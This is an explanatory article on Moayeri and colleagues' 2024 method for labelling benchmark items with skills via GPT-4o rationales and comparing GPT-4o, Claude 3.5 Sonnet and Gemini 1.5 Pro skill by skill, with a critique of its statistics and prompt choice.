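# Mazda Moayeri's skill-level evaluation of foundation models

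## What the paper asks and who wrote it

People who build or buy foundation models, the large general-purpose AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly use benchmarks to compare them. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, called items, with known answers. Some items include an image, such as a chart or a street photograph. An evaluator runs every model on every item and reports the share it gets right, called its aggregate accuracy. In skill-level evaluation, the evaluator tries to learn more from the same answers by sorting the items by the abilities they require and scoring each ability separately.

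In October 2024 Mazda Moayeri, a doctoral student at the University of Maryland, and eight co-authors proposed a way to do this sorting automatically. *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models* (Moayeri, Balachandran et al., 2024) starts from a near-tie on 12 benchmarks between three leading models of that year: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their overall accuracies were within 0.4 percentage points of one another, at about 68% each when the benchmarks are weighted by number of items. With more than 40,000 items, the sampling error on each score is roughly 0.2 points, so the order of the three means very little.

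Does it follow that the three models are equally good at everything? It doesn't, because aggregate accuracy is a weighted average. Suppose a test has 50 law questions and 50 chemistry questions. A model that gets 40 of the first and 28 of the second scores 68%, and so does a model with the two results swapped. A law firm and a chemistry lab should choose differently between them, and the total gives neither any help. (Real items are messier than this, since one item can call on several skills at once, and so skill scores don't add back up to the total.)

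Some of the differences appear when each benchmark is scored separately. On MMVP, a small benchmark that targets known failures of models that handle both images and text, GPT-4o scored 85.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 65.0%. On MathVista, which sets mathematics problems with pictures, Gemini 1.5 Pro led GPT-4o by 56.1% to 50.7%. These gaps have little effect on the pooled score because two large benchmarks, SEEDBench and MMLU Pro, supply more than 60% of the items. But even a single benchmark's score averages over different skills. A model that misses a MathVista problem gets the same score whether it misread the picture or got the algebra wrong.

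The models in this comparison are long out of date, but it is still hard to choose between models using headline benchmark scores. Nathan Lambert's *Lecture 12*, from a course on how developers refine models after initial training, gives an example from February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week. Their headline scores differed only slightly, and in Lambert's view the differences didn't show which model to use. He thinks people found the real differences by using the models, especially on long tasks. Moayeri and the co-authors look instead to existing benchmarks, which they expect still hold a good deal of unused information.

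### Skills and attributes

The method depends on distinguishing a test item's attributes from the skills it tests. Attributes are visible features of the item's content, such as its topic or type of image, while skills are things a solver must do to answer it. Moayeri and colleagues describe this as the difference between the "what" and the "how" of an item.

A test item might show two notes on a stave and ask which of four scales they belong to. Its topic, music, is an attribute. Recognising the treble clef is a skill, because a solver who can't do that can't name the notes. Grouping items by skill gives different groups from grouping them by attribute. Counting the apples in a photograph and counting the bars in a chart have almost no content in common, so an evaluator who groups by topic or image type would separate them. But a model that can't count will fail at both.

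Skills are harder to label than attributes because they often become clear only after someone works through the problem. Moayeri and coauthors therefore have GPT-4o write a rationale, or step-by-step solution, for each item and name the skill each step uses.

Researchers have good reason to distrust the rationales a model gives for its own answers, because they may not match the process that produced those answers. Several studies cited in the paper raise this concern. It matters much less here because the labels describe the question, not GPT-4o. A label like "treble clef recognition" is right if the question requires that skill, however GPT-4o came up with the label. Once a question has labels, evaluators can use them to score any model, including one whose developer lets outsiders see only its answers.

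The line between skill and attribute is less clear than the "how" and "what" formula suggests. The paper's instructions to GPT-4o include sample skill names under the headings of knowledge, perception and reasoning. One knowledge sample, "History, World War II Events, Battle of Stalingrad", is a topic, so a group of items with that label would look much like a group sorted by subject matter. The distinction is more useful for perception and reasoning, where the same operation (reading a symbol, ruling out options) appears under many topics. Legal skills such as "applying constitutional law", which feature in the paper's best-known comparison, seem to fall somewhere in between.

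### Why earlier methods fell short

Benchmark makers could instead tag each item by hand with the ability it tests. The image-and-text benchmarks MMBench and MMT-Bench both come with such tags. Moayeri and coauthors object mainly to the cost, which rises with the number of questions and with their difficulty, since harder questions need taggers with more expertise. As a result, most benchmarks have few ability tags or none, and those that have them use their own schemes. Evaluators then can't pool the items that test one ability across several benchmarks, even where the benchmarks plainly overlap. This matters most for rarer abilities, which may have only a handful of items in any one benchmark but a usable number in all of them together.

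Automatic grouping avoids the cost, and Moayeri had worked on it. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2023), in *PRIME*, with Moayeri as third author, looked for weak spots in image classifiers, models that name the main object in a picture. Earlier methods had first clustered the misclassified images and then tried to describe each cluster in words, and the words often fitted badly. PRIME reverses the order. A tagging model first lists plain words for each image, such as "grass", "white" or "zoo". The program then goes through combinations of tags within a class and reports a combination as a failure mode if it passes three tests:

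- At least *s* images carry all the tags.
- The classifier's accuracy on those images is lower than its accuracy on the whole class by at least a margin *a*.
- Every tag is needed, meaning that dropping any one of them leaves a group of images that is easier by a set amount (typically 10 points for a pair of tags, 5 for three and 2.5 for four).

With *s* at 30 images and *a* at 30 points, a search over 88,400 images in 17 classes found 132 failure modes in under five minutes. For example, the classifier got 81.96% of fox pictures right overall, but 47.83% of those with a fox standing in dry grass and 35.29% of those in a zoo where the tagger had also detected something white. Rezaei and colleagues also checked that failure modes found on one set of images held up on images the search had not used, which gives some protection against flukes from searching so many combinations.

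The 2024 paper gives "fails on *white* foxes" as an example of what such methods can discover and "fails on *counting*" as an example of what they miss. (The first phrase is slightly more specific than PRIME's finding, since the white object in its zoo pictures may not be the fox.) PRIME misses counting because it can only combine words for what is in the picture. It didn't need to cover skills like counting, because a classifier's only job is to name the object, and only the content of the image varies. A general-purpose model may read a chart in one item and work out a molar mass in the next, so it makes sense to ask which operation went wrong.

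### Moayeri's path to the paper

The University of Maryland lists interpretability and robustness as Moayeri's research focus and Soheil Feizi as the doctoral adviser. The skill paper fits a line of work that began with vision models' reliance on spurious cues, which are features that often accompany an object but aren't part of it. For example, otters often appear with water, so a classifier that relies on the water may miss an otter on dry land. In *PhD Preliminary*, the December 2023 talk proposing the thesis, Moayeri (2023) gave the aim as finding failure modes before they cause harm, so that developers can fix them in a more targeted way.

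Moayeri next took the same concern to language models. In *WorldBench*, Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024) asked 20 models for 11 World Bank statistics, such as population or carbon dioxide emissions, for about 200 countries, which came to 2,225 questions per model. They scored an answer *a* against the true value *b* by absolute relative error, |*a* − *b*| / max(*a*, *b*), which is 0 for a perfect answer and can't exceed 1. The average error was about 0.32 for countries in North America and in Europe and Central Asia, and about 1.5 times as high for Sub-Saharan Africa. All 20 models showed geographic disparities. An overall error rate would have hidden these disparities, much as overall accuracy hides a classifier's trouble with foxes in dry grass.

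Every question in WorldBench was tied to a country, and the World Bank had already sorted countries into regions and income groups. Nobody had sorted the questions in general benchmarks by skill, so for the next project a person or a model had to group them first.

Moayeri did that project as an intern at Microsoft Research in 2024. The dissertation, *Trust through Transparency* (Moayeri, 2025), covers work ranging from the otter out of water to language models that are nearly three times worse at recalling facts about Somalia than about Sweden. Its abstract also describes using auxiliary models to organise data and to put into words the subsets where a model struggles. In both PRIME and the skill paper, one model labels the data so that people can see where another fails.

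### The co-authors and Eureka

Seven of the nine authors list Microsoft Research AI Frontiers as an affiliation: Moayeri, Vidhisha Balachandran, Varun Chandrasekaran, Safoora Yousefi, Besmira Nushi, Neel Joshi and Vibhav Vineet. Of the other two, Feizi is at the University of Maryland and Thomas Fel is at Harvard's Kempner Institute. Moayeri is also at Maryland, and Chandrasekaran is also at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. The paper credits Balachandran and Chandrasekaran with equal contributions and names Vineet as a co-principal investigator.

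Moayeri and colleagues posted the preprint in October 2024 and released the code in January 2025, along with the rationales and skill labels for all 12 benchmarks. They presented the work as a poster at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, on 25 April 2025.

Five of the Microsoft authors (Balachandran, Joshi, Nushi, Vineet and Yousefi) had also worked on a related paper, *EUREKA* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which came out a month before the skill paper. *EUREKA* evaluated 12 models but avoided ranking them by a single score. As a rule of thumb, it used benchmarks, or conditions within benchmarks, on which at least about half the models scored under 80%, because a test that every model passes can't distinguish between them. It also broke the results down by subcategory. In a test of geometric reasoning, for example,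 Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate at ordering objects by depth and Gemini 1.5 Pro at ordering them by height. It concluded that no single model was best, though a few came out on top more often than the rest.

The blog post announcing Microsoft's *Eureka* project asks nearly the same question as the skill paper, whether models with similar scores are "all comparable, if not the same". It answers by comparing the models to triathletes. Two triathletes with limited training time can finish together with quite different splits, because each may work hard on one discipline and settle for a decent result in the others. This seems right as a description of the scores, but it is a guess about their cause, since outsiders can't see what the companies trained their models on. For that reason, the skill paper doesn't try to explain the strengths and weaknesses it reports.

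Eureka still relied on subcategories that benchmark makers or the evaluators had defined in advance, and most of these are attributes in the sense above, such as academic discipline or an author's popularity. The skill paper keeps the idea of splitting up the score but replaces the predefined categories with ones that a model infers.

Eureka also reports that a model's results can vary when the same prompts are rerun, which matters for anyone who splits scores finely. Balachandran and colleagues ran identical prompts three times with randomness set as low as possible, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's results still disagreed across runs on 26% of a sample from MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with images. Variation of this kind could move subcategory scores by 1 to 4 points. It may therefore fully explain a 2-point gap between two models on a small group of items, but is much less likely to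 explain a gap of 15 or 20 points.

### The case for model help in reading tests

Moayeri and coauthors have argued publicly for skill-level evaluation on practical and longer-term grounds. The practical argument is that averages hide what developers need to know to improve a model. "We can only improve what we can measure", they write, and a developer who learns that a model is weak at a particular skill can collect test items and training data for that skill. Someone choosing between finished models can use the same information to pick the one that suits the job.

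Moayeri and colleagues reassure readers in a footnote that they are not alone if they don't recognise some of the skill names, because many current benchmarks ask questions that are hard for anyone outside the relevant field. In the longer term, the team expects that questions will get harder as models improve and that few people will be qualified to annotate test items by hand. Help from a strong model in making sense of test data would then matter more and more. They link this to scalable oversight, which is research on how people can supervise AI systems with the help of AI when the work gets too difficult for them to check alone.

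The link is real but fairly narrow, because the benchmark's answer key still decides whether a model is right, and GPT-4o only describes what each question demands. This requires less trust in GPT-4o than letting it grade the answers. But the same shortage of experts is a problem here too, since people who can't solve a question will have trouble telling whether GPT-4o has named the right skills for it. Moayeri and coauthors first address this by having other models check the labels and human reviewers check a smaller sample.

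## Tagging test items with skills and grouping them

GPT-4o produces the labels by solving each test item in writing. Moayeri and colleagues instruct it to use one skill per step. At each step, it must name the skill, cite the evidence it relied on (a phrase in the question, an earlier result or a region of the image) and state its conclusion. It must also give each skill at least three names, from broad to narrow. Because every solution has the same layout, a short program can extract the skill names, a process the researchers call rationale parsing.

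They ask for several names because broad and narrow ones are useful in different ways. A developer learns more about what a model can't do from a narrow name such as "treble clef recognition" than from a broad one such as "visual recognition". But few items share the narrow name, while the broad one covers enough items for a reliable accuracy figure.

### A music question, step by step

Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues, in *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Tradeoffs of Foundation Models*, the conference poster for the paper, show the procedure on item 744 of MMMU. The item shows two notes on a stave and asks whether the interval between them is perfect, major, minor or diminished. GPT-4o's solution begins like this:

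1. It recognises the image as notes on a treble stave. The names for this skill are "perception", "visual recognition", "symbol identification" and "treble clef recognition".
2. It reads the notes as B and E. The names are "perception", "visual recognition", "note identification" and "pitch recognition".
3. It works out the interval. The names are "knowledge", "music theory", "interval identification" and "pitch relationships".

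Step 2 is wrong. GPT-4o reads the notes as B and E, but they are B flat and C, as Moayeri and colleagues admit in a footnote. B and E are a perfect fourth or fifth apart, while B flat and C are a major second or minor seventh apart, depending on which is lower, so anyone who reasons correctly from GPT-4o's notes will pick the wrong option. The skill labels are still right, because a solver has to recognise the clef, read the notes and know how intervals work. GPT-4o listed all of these skills, including note reading, which it then got wrong.

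The method depends on this happening often, since the items most worth testing on are those that strong models sometimes miss. Even the instructions include an example, a sample solution to a question about two notes and four possible scales. GPT-4o wrote the solution and the researchers corrected it by hand. It still states that the F sharp major scale contains A rather than A sharp, but the skills it lists are reasonable.

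### From skill names to slices

The researchers ran the procedure on 12 benchmarks. They chose benchmarks that were popular, judging by recent model releases and download counts, and on which the best model still scored below 90%. Eleven contain images and range in size from 218 items (MMVet) to 14,232 (SEEDBench). The twelfth, MMLU Pro, has 12,032 text-only questions. The researchers favoured benchmarks with images because text-only tasks already had many detailed benchmarks.

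GPT-4o wrote 202,000 steps and 690,000 skill names for 46,000 items, or about four steps and 15 names per item. (The paper doesn't explain why the benchmark sizes listed beside its results add up to only 41,660.) Many names recur, as "perception" and "visual recognition" do in the music item, so only 128,000 are distinct.

A skill-slice is the set of all items that share a skill, whichever benchmark they come from. Moayeri and colleagues use only slices with at least 100 items. They call the number arbitrary, but some minimum is necessary because scores on small slices are imprecise. If a model gets 68% of a 100-item slice right, the standard error on that score is nearly 5 points, against about 1.5 points with 1,000 items. Only 278 of the 128,000 skill names reached the minimum before any merging.

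Some names fall short only because GPT-4o words the same skill in different ways. To merge these, the researchers turn every name into a text embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then compare two embeddings *u* and *v* by their cosine similarity:

sim(*u*, *v*) = *u*·*v* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

Two embeddings have a similarity of 1 when they point in exactly the same direction. "Trigonometry" and "trigonometric calculation" score 0.95, the minimum for joining a cluster. The team gives each cluster the name closest to its centre. They repeat the clustering two or three times, until at most 0.5% of cluster names score 0.95 or higher with another cluster name.

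Merging duplicate skill names raised the number of usable slices, meaning those with at least 100 items, from 278 to 332. The number rose because some skills reached 100 items only after their names were merged. Suppose "trigonometry" had 70 items and "trigonometric calculation" had 60, with 10 items carrying both names. Neither would be usable alone, but together they would cover 120 items. Merging two names that each had at least 100 items would reduce the count by one, but evidently this happened less often.

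Pooling the benchmarks helps rarer skills for the same reason. The team got 51% more slices by pooling than by taking each benchmark separately, so at least a third of the slices depend on pooling.

The 332 slices measure fewer than 332 separate abilities. Since each step has broad and narrow names, one slice often sits largely inside another, and a model's result on "symbol identification" partly repeats its result on "treble clef recognition". The strict threshold also keeps some synonyms apart. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers treat names with a similarity above 0.85 as possible paraphrases, yet two wordings that score 0.9 may end up as separate slices, each missing items that belong in the other. They accept this because looser clusters would mix different skills and be harder to name. *EvalTree* (2025) makes the nesting explicit by arranging model-written capability descriptions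 in a tree, from general to specific.

### Why not just ask for a list?

Having GPT-4o write out solutions, or rationales, costs more than prompting it directly to list the relevant skills. Moayeri and colleagues compared the two approaches on 1,195 items, roughly 100 from each benchmark. Rationales gave an average of 9.98 different skills per item, against 6.32 for direct prompting. Direct prompting gave no skills on about 4% of items because GPT-4o answered the question instead.

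The researchers also estimated the size of each skill's slice by counting the items in the full corpus that had a label with a similarity of at least 0.95 to that skill.

| Matching items in the corpus | Skills from direct prompting | Skills from rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 2,494 | 2,399 |
| 10–24 | 525 | 560 |
| 25–49 | 341 | 451 |
| 50–99 | 318 | 409 |
| 100–249 | 288 | 491 |
| 250–999 | 185 | 290 |
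| 1,000 or more | 123 | 164 |

Direct prompting more often produced skill names that were too specific to use. 58% of its skills matched fewer than 10 items, compared with 50% for rationales. In the 100 to 249 item range, where skills are still fairly specific but have enough items to score, rationales produced 491 skills and direct prompting produced 288.

However, this comparison favours rationales because the labels in the corpus all came from rationale parsing. A skill worded in that style was more likely to match them than one from a plain list. The rationale prompt also asked for several names per skill, from broad to narrow, while the direct prompt asked for short, specific phrases. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the difference. An evaluator could presumably ask for broad and narrow names without asking for a solution, but the team didn't test that.

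They also didn't measure whether rationales give better labels, as opposed to more of them. Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) provide some later evidence in *SkillEval*, a system in which GPT-4o-mini normally labels items from the question alone. For 2,470 mathematics and science items, they also showed it the benchmark's own solution. This changed the labels a good deal. On a scale where 1 means identical wording, labels made with and without the solution overlapped by 0.37, compared with 0.73 for two runs without it. But another model, which judged 600 pairs of label sets blind, showed no overall preference. It chose the labels made with the solution in 49.6% of the 357 pairs on which it gave a clear and consistent verdict. It chose them more often on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions (61%), and less often on the mathematics problems (41%). Solutions may help most when the question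 alone gives little sign of what it requires, though one small model's preferences are weak evidence.

Rationales are also useful regardless of the number of labels, because they tie each skill to a particular step and conclusion, which researchers can turn into a short question about that skill alone.

### Checking the labels

Since these items have no answer key for skills, Moayeri and colleagues use other models to check the labels. A verifier model receives an item and a list of skills, and marks each skill as relevant or not. Half the skills are GPT-4o's labels for the item, and the other half are decoys taken from elsewhere in the corpus. Without decoys, a verifier that accepted everything would make the labels look perfect.

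A decoy mustn't be a rewording of a real label, or the verifier would be right to accept it. If *S* is the set of all skill names and *S*ₓ the set that GPT-4o gave to item *x*, the researchers draw decoys at random from

{ *s* ∈ *S* : max sim(*s*, *s*ᵢ) ≤ 0.85, over all *s*ᵢ ∈ *S*ₓ }

In other words, even the real label most similar to the decoy can have a similarity of at most 0.85.

The verifiers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo, checked 100 skills per benchmark. On average they marked 94.1% of GPT-4o's labels as relevant, and they rarely accepted a decoy. Human reviewers checked a smaller set of 640 skills, marked 95.7% as relevant, and agreed with the verifiers 92.8% of the time. The verifiers' relevance rate was about the same whether or not GPT-4o had answered the item correctly, so the music item is not an exception. The researchers still recommend repeating the check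 on any new benchmark, because the labels may get worse as questions get harder.

These results make it unlikely that GPT-4o often invents skills unrelated to the item, but the check is fairly easy to pass. In a corpus this varied, most random decoys will be obviously wrong, such as a chemistry skill attached to a music question. A verifier that rejects them might still accept a plausible skill that the item doesn't need. Broad names also raise the score, since "perception" is relevant to almost any question with an image. "Relevant" is also a looser standard than "required", the standard Arda and colleagues gave their human reviewers. Those reviewers accepted 83.6% of that system's labels.

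Moayeri and colleagues also had the three verifier models write their own labels from the same prompt. They counted a label as matched if the other model's list contained one with a similarity of at least 0.85. Agreement was a little lower than in the relevance check, where the verifiers agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. It seems easier for models to agree that a skill is relevant than to produce the same list, and the researchers take this as a sign that the lists may be incomplete.

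### Finding items by skill

Once items have skill labels, an evaluator can search for a skill and retrieve items that require it. Moayeri and colleagues used this search to compare their labels with older ways of grouping items. They took 20 skills from MMBench and had each method find 20 items per skill, first in MMT-Bench alone and then in all the benchmarks except MMBench. Some of the other methods used embeddings of the image, the question text or both. Others used attributes, either the 162 categories that MMT-Bench's makers supply or content tags from GPT-4o.

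The score was precision, the share of retrieved items that involve the skill. On MMT-Bench, skill labels beat the other methods by 18 to 45.5 percentage points, and attributes did better than embeddings. In the wider search, which left out the attribute methods because of cost and availability, skill labels beat embeddings by 32.5 to 50.75 points. Embeddings likely did worse because they mostly capture what a picture and question are about.

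The margins are large, but GPT-4o both wrote the skill labels and judged which retrieved items were relevant, so the test partly measures whether its judgments are consistent with its own labels. The human check makes it unlikely that this explains the whole lead, but human judges would have given a cleaner result. The attribute tags were also at a disadvantage because the researchers had instructed GPT-4o not to mention skills in them.

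Precision is also limited because it ignores whatever a search fails to find. A method can score 100% on its 20 items and miss hundreds of others that need the same skill.

### Skills that GPT-4o leaves out

Missing labels are the weakest point of the method. The relevance check covers only the skills that GPT-4o lists, so it can't detect skills that GPT-4o missed. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge this and consider omissions a more likely problem than irrelevant labels. They add that a complete list may be impossible because most skills break down into smaller ones. Arda and colleagues acknowledge that their human check also can't detect missing skills.

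The paper correctly argues that omissions don't distort slice accuracy as long as they are random. Suppose 200 items require counting and GPT-4o fails to list it for 60 of them, chosen by chance. The remaining 140 are a random sample of the 200, so a model's accuracy on them is slightly noisier but not biased.

But there is little reason to expect GPT-4o's omissions to be random. When the counting in an item is trivial, GPT-4o may not list it as a separate step. The counting slice would then contain too many hard items, and every model's score on it would be too low. For skills that are easy to overlook, such as noticing that an exception to a legal rule applies, the slice can contain too few hard items, making scores too high. If GPT-4o misses the exception, it will probably both get the item wrong and leave the skill off the list. This is a particular problem because GPT-4o is also one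 of the models being compared.

Suppose GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are equally good at spotting exceptions, and each gets 140 of 200 such items right, or 70%. On 20 of the 60 items it gets wrong, GPT-4o doesn't list the skill, so those items drop out of the slice. GPT-4o now has 140 right out of 180, or 78%. If Claude's mistakes are unrelated to GPT-4o's, Claude will have got about 14 of the 20 missing items right. That leaves it with 126 out of 180, which is still 70%. The slice would show GPT-4o with an eight-point lead that doesn't exist. (The lead would be smaller if the two models tended to fail on the same items.)

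Nobody has shown that this happens in the corpus. In the music item, GPT-4o misread the notes but still listed note-reading, and perception errors may often be like that, because the question makes it obvious that someone has to read the notes. Omissions seem more likely with specialist knowledge, where a solver who doesn't know a rule may not know that the question depends on it. One could test this by taking the skills that Claude or Gemini lists for an item and GPT-4o doesn't, and checking whether GPT-4o is unusually inaccurate on those items. Moayeri and colleagues had labels from both models but report only overall agreement.

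Designers of educational tests have the same problem. They record which skills each question needs in a table called a Q-matrix, and they call a missing entry underspecification. *Assessing the Performance of Diagnostic Classification Models in Small Sample Contexts* (2021) notes that even experts often make errors in these tables, and that the errors make diagnoses of test-takers less accurate. According to *Modification Indices for Diagnostic Classification Models* (2020), statistical checks on the test-takers' answers can reveal missing entries. Roughly, if people who are weak at a skill keep failing a question not labeled with that skill, the label may belong there. Such a check needs many test-takers. The 2024 paper covers only six models, but Arda and colleagues had answers from 3,811.

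The published data, which the paper calls the Skill-Index, includes GPT-4o's labels and the finished slices, so readers can check the labels for gaps. Moayeri and colleagues list its repository, Skill Slice Insights, on the paper's Microsoft Research page.

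## Comparing models skill by skill

To compare models on a skill, Moayeri and colleagues start from slice accuracy, the share of a slice's items that a model answers correctly. They set one model's slice accuracy *a*₁ against the average of the other two:

gap = *a*₁ − (*a*₂ + *a*₃) / 2

The three models were GPT-4o (13 May 2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20 June 2024, not the October revision of the same name) and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for which the paper gives no version date. To study changes between releases, the team added an earlier model from each company: GPT-4 Turbo (9 April 2024), Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro.

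### Differences between companies

The largest gaps were about 20%. Gemini 1.5 Pro was 18% more accurate than the average of the other two models at computing molar mass and 19% less accurate at applying constitutional law. These are almost certainly percentage points, because the same sentence of the abstract gives the models' overall accuracies as within 0.4% of one another, and the pooled scores range from 67.7% to 68.1%, a difference of 0.4 points, or 0.6% in relative terms.

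Gemini was strong across mathematics and science, and nearly all its worst skills concerned law. GPT-4o did best on visual skills such as telling colours apart and locating objects, leading by 16.7% on identifying traffic signals, but it trailed on various mathematical skills. In their conference poster, Moayeri and colleagues list chart understanding as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's strength and counting and visual details as its weaknesses.

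Some of these differences already show in the scores for whole benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82.3% on MMC, a benchmark of charts, against 77.7% for GPT-4o and 75.4% for Gemini. GPT-4o led on RealWorld-QA, which tests understanding of everyday scenes, with 76.0%, while the other two scored 71.8% and 68.1%. Gemini's weakness in law doesn't show. MMLU Pro mixes law with 13 other subjects, and Gemini scored highest of the three on it.

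### Changes between releases

Gemini 1.0 Pro can't take images, so the team compared releases only on the text-only items, which all come from MMLU Pro.

In each model family, some skills improved by more than twice the average and others not at all. The GPT and Claude models gained most on legal skills, and the Gemini models on mathematics and science. Gemini 1.5 Pro was no better than its predecessor at "understanding legal procedures". Moayeri and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 3 Opus by about 50% on many law slices.

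It is less clear that this 50% means percentage points. MMLU Pro questions mostly have ten options, so guessing gets about 10%. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 70% on a law slice, a 50-point rise would mean Claude 3 Opus scored only 20%, not far above guessing. A relative rise of 50%, say from 36% to 54%, seems more plausible, but the paper normally uses "%" for points and labels relative changes. Either would be a big change between two models released a few months apart.

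The researchers don't explain these differences, but they offer one guess, that legal skills may have been a recent priority for OpenAI and Anthropic.

### How big does a gap have to be?

The paper sets a minimum slice size of 100 items but doesn't test whether each gap is bigger than chance would produce. As a rough check, a model with a true accuracy of 70% has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 4.6 points on 100 items. The gap also includes the error in the average of the other two models' scores. If all three models' answers are independent, the gap's standard error is √(1 + ¼ + ¼) ≈ 1.22 times as large, or about 5.6 points.

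An 18-point gap is then 3.2 standard errors. For one skill chosen in advance, chance would produce a gap that large, in either direction, about once in 750 tries. But comparing three models in pairs on 332 slices gives 996 gaps, and the researchers reported the largest ones. If the models were equally good at everything and every slice had 100 items, chance would produce about 1.3 gaps of 18 points or more. So one such gap on a 100-item slice is weak evidence that the models differ in that skill.

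With 250 items in a slice, the standard error of the gap falls to about 3.5 points, so an 18-point gap is five standard errors. A strict correction for 996 comparisons, which keeps the risk of even one false alarm under 5%, requires a gap of about 4.1 standard errors, or 23 points at 100 items and 14 points at 250. The molar mass result would therefore meet the threshold with 250 items but not with 100. Anyone relying on a particular gap can count the items in the slices that Moayeri and colleagues released and repeat the calculation. Small slices are probably common, since about half of the rationale-derived skills that matched at least 100 items in the trial of labelling prompts described earlier matched fewer than 250.

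However, assuming that the models' answers are independent overstates the standard error. Models tend to fail on the same hard items, and the errors they share cancel out when one score is subtracted from another. If the correlation between any two models' results is *r*, the standard error of the difference is multiplied by √(1 − *r*). With an assumed *r* of 0.4, the standard error would be 4.3 points at 100 items, and an 18-point gap would just pass the strict test.

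Even a gap that passes is likely to be too large. The most extreme of 996 gaps are there partly because luck pushed them in the right direction. For illustration, say that true gaps vary across skills with a standard deviation of 6 points and an average of zero, and that the sampling error is 5.6 points. The best estimate of the true gap behind an observed 18 points is then

18 × 6² / (6² + 5.6²) ≈ 9.6 points

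This difference is still real, but about half the size of the reported one. With 250 items per slice, the estimate would be about 13 points.

Chance could also produce the finding that some skills improved by more than twice the average and others not at all. The standard error of the difference between two models on 100 items is about 6.5 points, again assuming independence. If a new model were exactly 8 points better at every skill, about one slice in nine would show no improvement, and another one in nine would show a gain of more than 16 points. The pattern by itself is therefore poor evidence that progress was uneven. A 50-point rise is much better evidence, as is an 18-point rise that appears in several separate sets of items.

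### Several law slices, one set of questions

That nearly all of Gemini's worst skills are legal looks like strong confirmation. Surely chance wouldn't pick out so many related skills?

Broad and narrow skill slices overlap. A question on constitutional law, for example, may also require the solver to interpret a rule and apply it to facts, so it can count in half a dozen law slices. If Gemini happens to get that question wrong, its accuracy falls on all of them.

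For two slices of equal size, the correlation between their chance errors is the fraction of items they share. If every two of five law slices share 80% of their items, the average of all five is about as precise as the average of 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.8) ≈ 1.2 slices with no items in common. The overlap doesn't change how many large gaps chance produces on average, but it makes them cluster in related skills, which a reader would mistake for a real pattern.

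In the comparison of releases, all the law items come from MMLU Pro. In the comparison of companies, nearly all of them probably do, since the other 11 benchmarks use images and none specialises in law. Any peculiarity in how MMLU Pro words its law questions, or in how a model responds to them, will therefore affect every law slice in the same direction. Adding more questions from the same benchmark would reduce sampling error but not this bias.

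This doesn't mean the legal gap is due to chance. A broad slice covering all the law questions would have many more than 100 items, and chance would be unlikely to explain a gap of even 10 points on it. But the strength of the evidence depends on the number of different questions, so counting slices overstates it.

### Short answers and worked answers

The prompt is a bigger worry than sampling error. Moayeri and colleagues told every model to "Be concise", to write "ANSWER:" followed by its answer and, on multiple-choice questions, to give only the letter. They recognise that better prompts would raise accuracy, but they used a single simple one so that no model would benefit from more prompt tuning than the others.

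Models of this generation did much better on hard questions when they wrote out their reasoning first. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), who introduced the *MMLU-Pro* benchmark, found that this raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 19%. Their scores with written reasoning are far above those in the skill paper. They didn't include Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but CodeSOTA, a site that collects benchmark results, lists a score for it with the same kind of prompt.

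| Model | Concise prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59.5% | 69.0% | 9.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.5% | 76.1% | 17.6 |
| GPT-4o | 56.1% | 72.6% | 16.5 |

If the concise prompt had cost each model the same, the gaps between models would survive. It didn't. Gemini lost 7 or 8 points less than the other two, and it went from last place with written reasoning to first place without it. (The real difference may be a little smaller or larger, because Wang's team gave the other models five worked examples per subject and Gemini none.)

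The scores by subject, all with written reasoning, raise more doubts:

| Subject | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.8% | 76.1% | 72.8% | 69.6% |
| Physics | 61.0% | 74.7% | 70.4% | 69.7% |
| Engineering | 35.9% | 55.0% | 48.7% | 48.4% |
| History | 67.7% | 70.1% | 65.6% | 61.4% |
| Law | 51.2% | 51.0% | 50.8% | 53.5% |
| Psychology | 78.3% | 79.2% | 77.2% | 76.3% |

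Here GPT-4o is ahead of Gemini in mathematics, physics and engineering, but in the skill paper Gemini is ahead in these subjects. Computing a molar mass means looking up several atomic weights, multiplying and adding, which is hard to do without writing anything down. Gemini may have been better at doing such sums without written working. It may also have written out more working than the other models despite the instruction to "Be concise", in which case the slice partly measures how literally each model took that instruction. Comparing the lengths of the three models' answers would help distinguish these explanations.

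The law scores are harder to reconcile with the skill paper's account. GPT-4o and Gemini are 0.2 points apart, so Gemini could be 19 points below the average of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on all these questions only if Claude scored about 89%. Constitutional law is only part of law and could be an exception, but the paper found Gemini behind on legal skills in general.

The guess about developers' priorities also looks weaker. The skill paper reports that legal skills improved most from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues tested the same version of GPT-4 Turbo on the same benchmark and found no improvement in law, while engineering rose by 19 points and mathematics and physics by more than 13. OpenAI may instead have improved the model's ability to answer law questions without written reasoning, or its handling of this kind of prompt.

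It isn't obvious why short answers would hurt Gemini so much in law, which involves little calculation. Refusals or answers in the wrong format could produce the same gap. Someone would have to read the wrong answers to find out.

The slice accuracies still validly measure how well these models did when asked for brief answers, which plenty of users want. But lower accuracy on these items under this prompt is not enough to conclude that a model is worse at law. An evaluator repeating the comparison should run at least two prompts and trust mainly the gaps that appear across them.

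### Trees of capabilities

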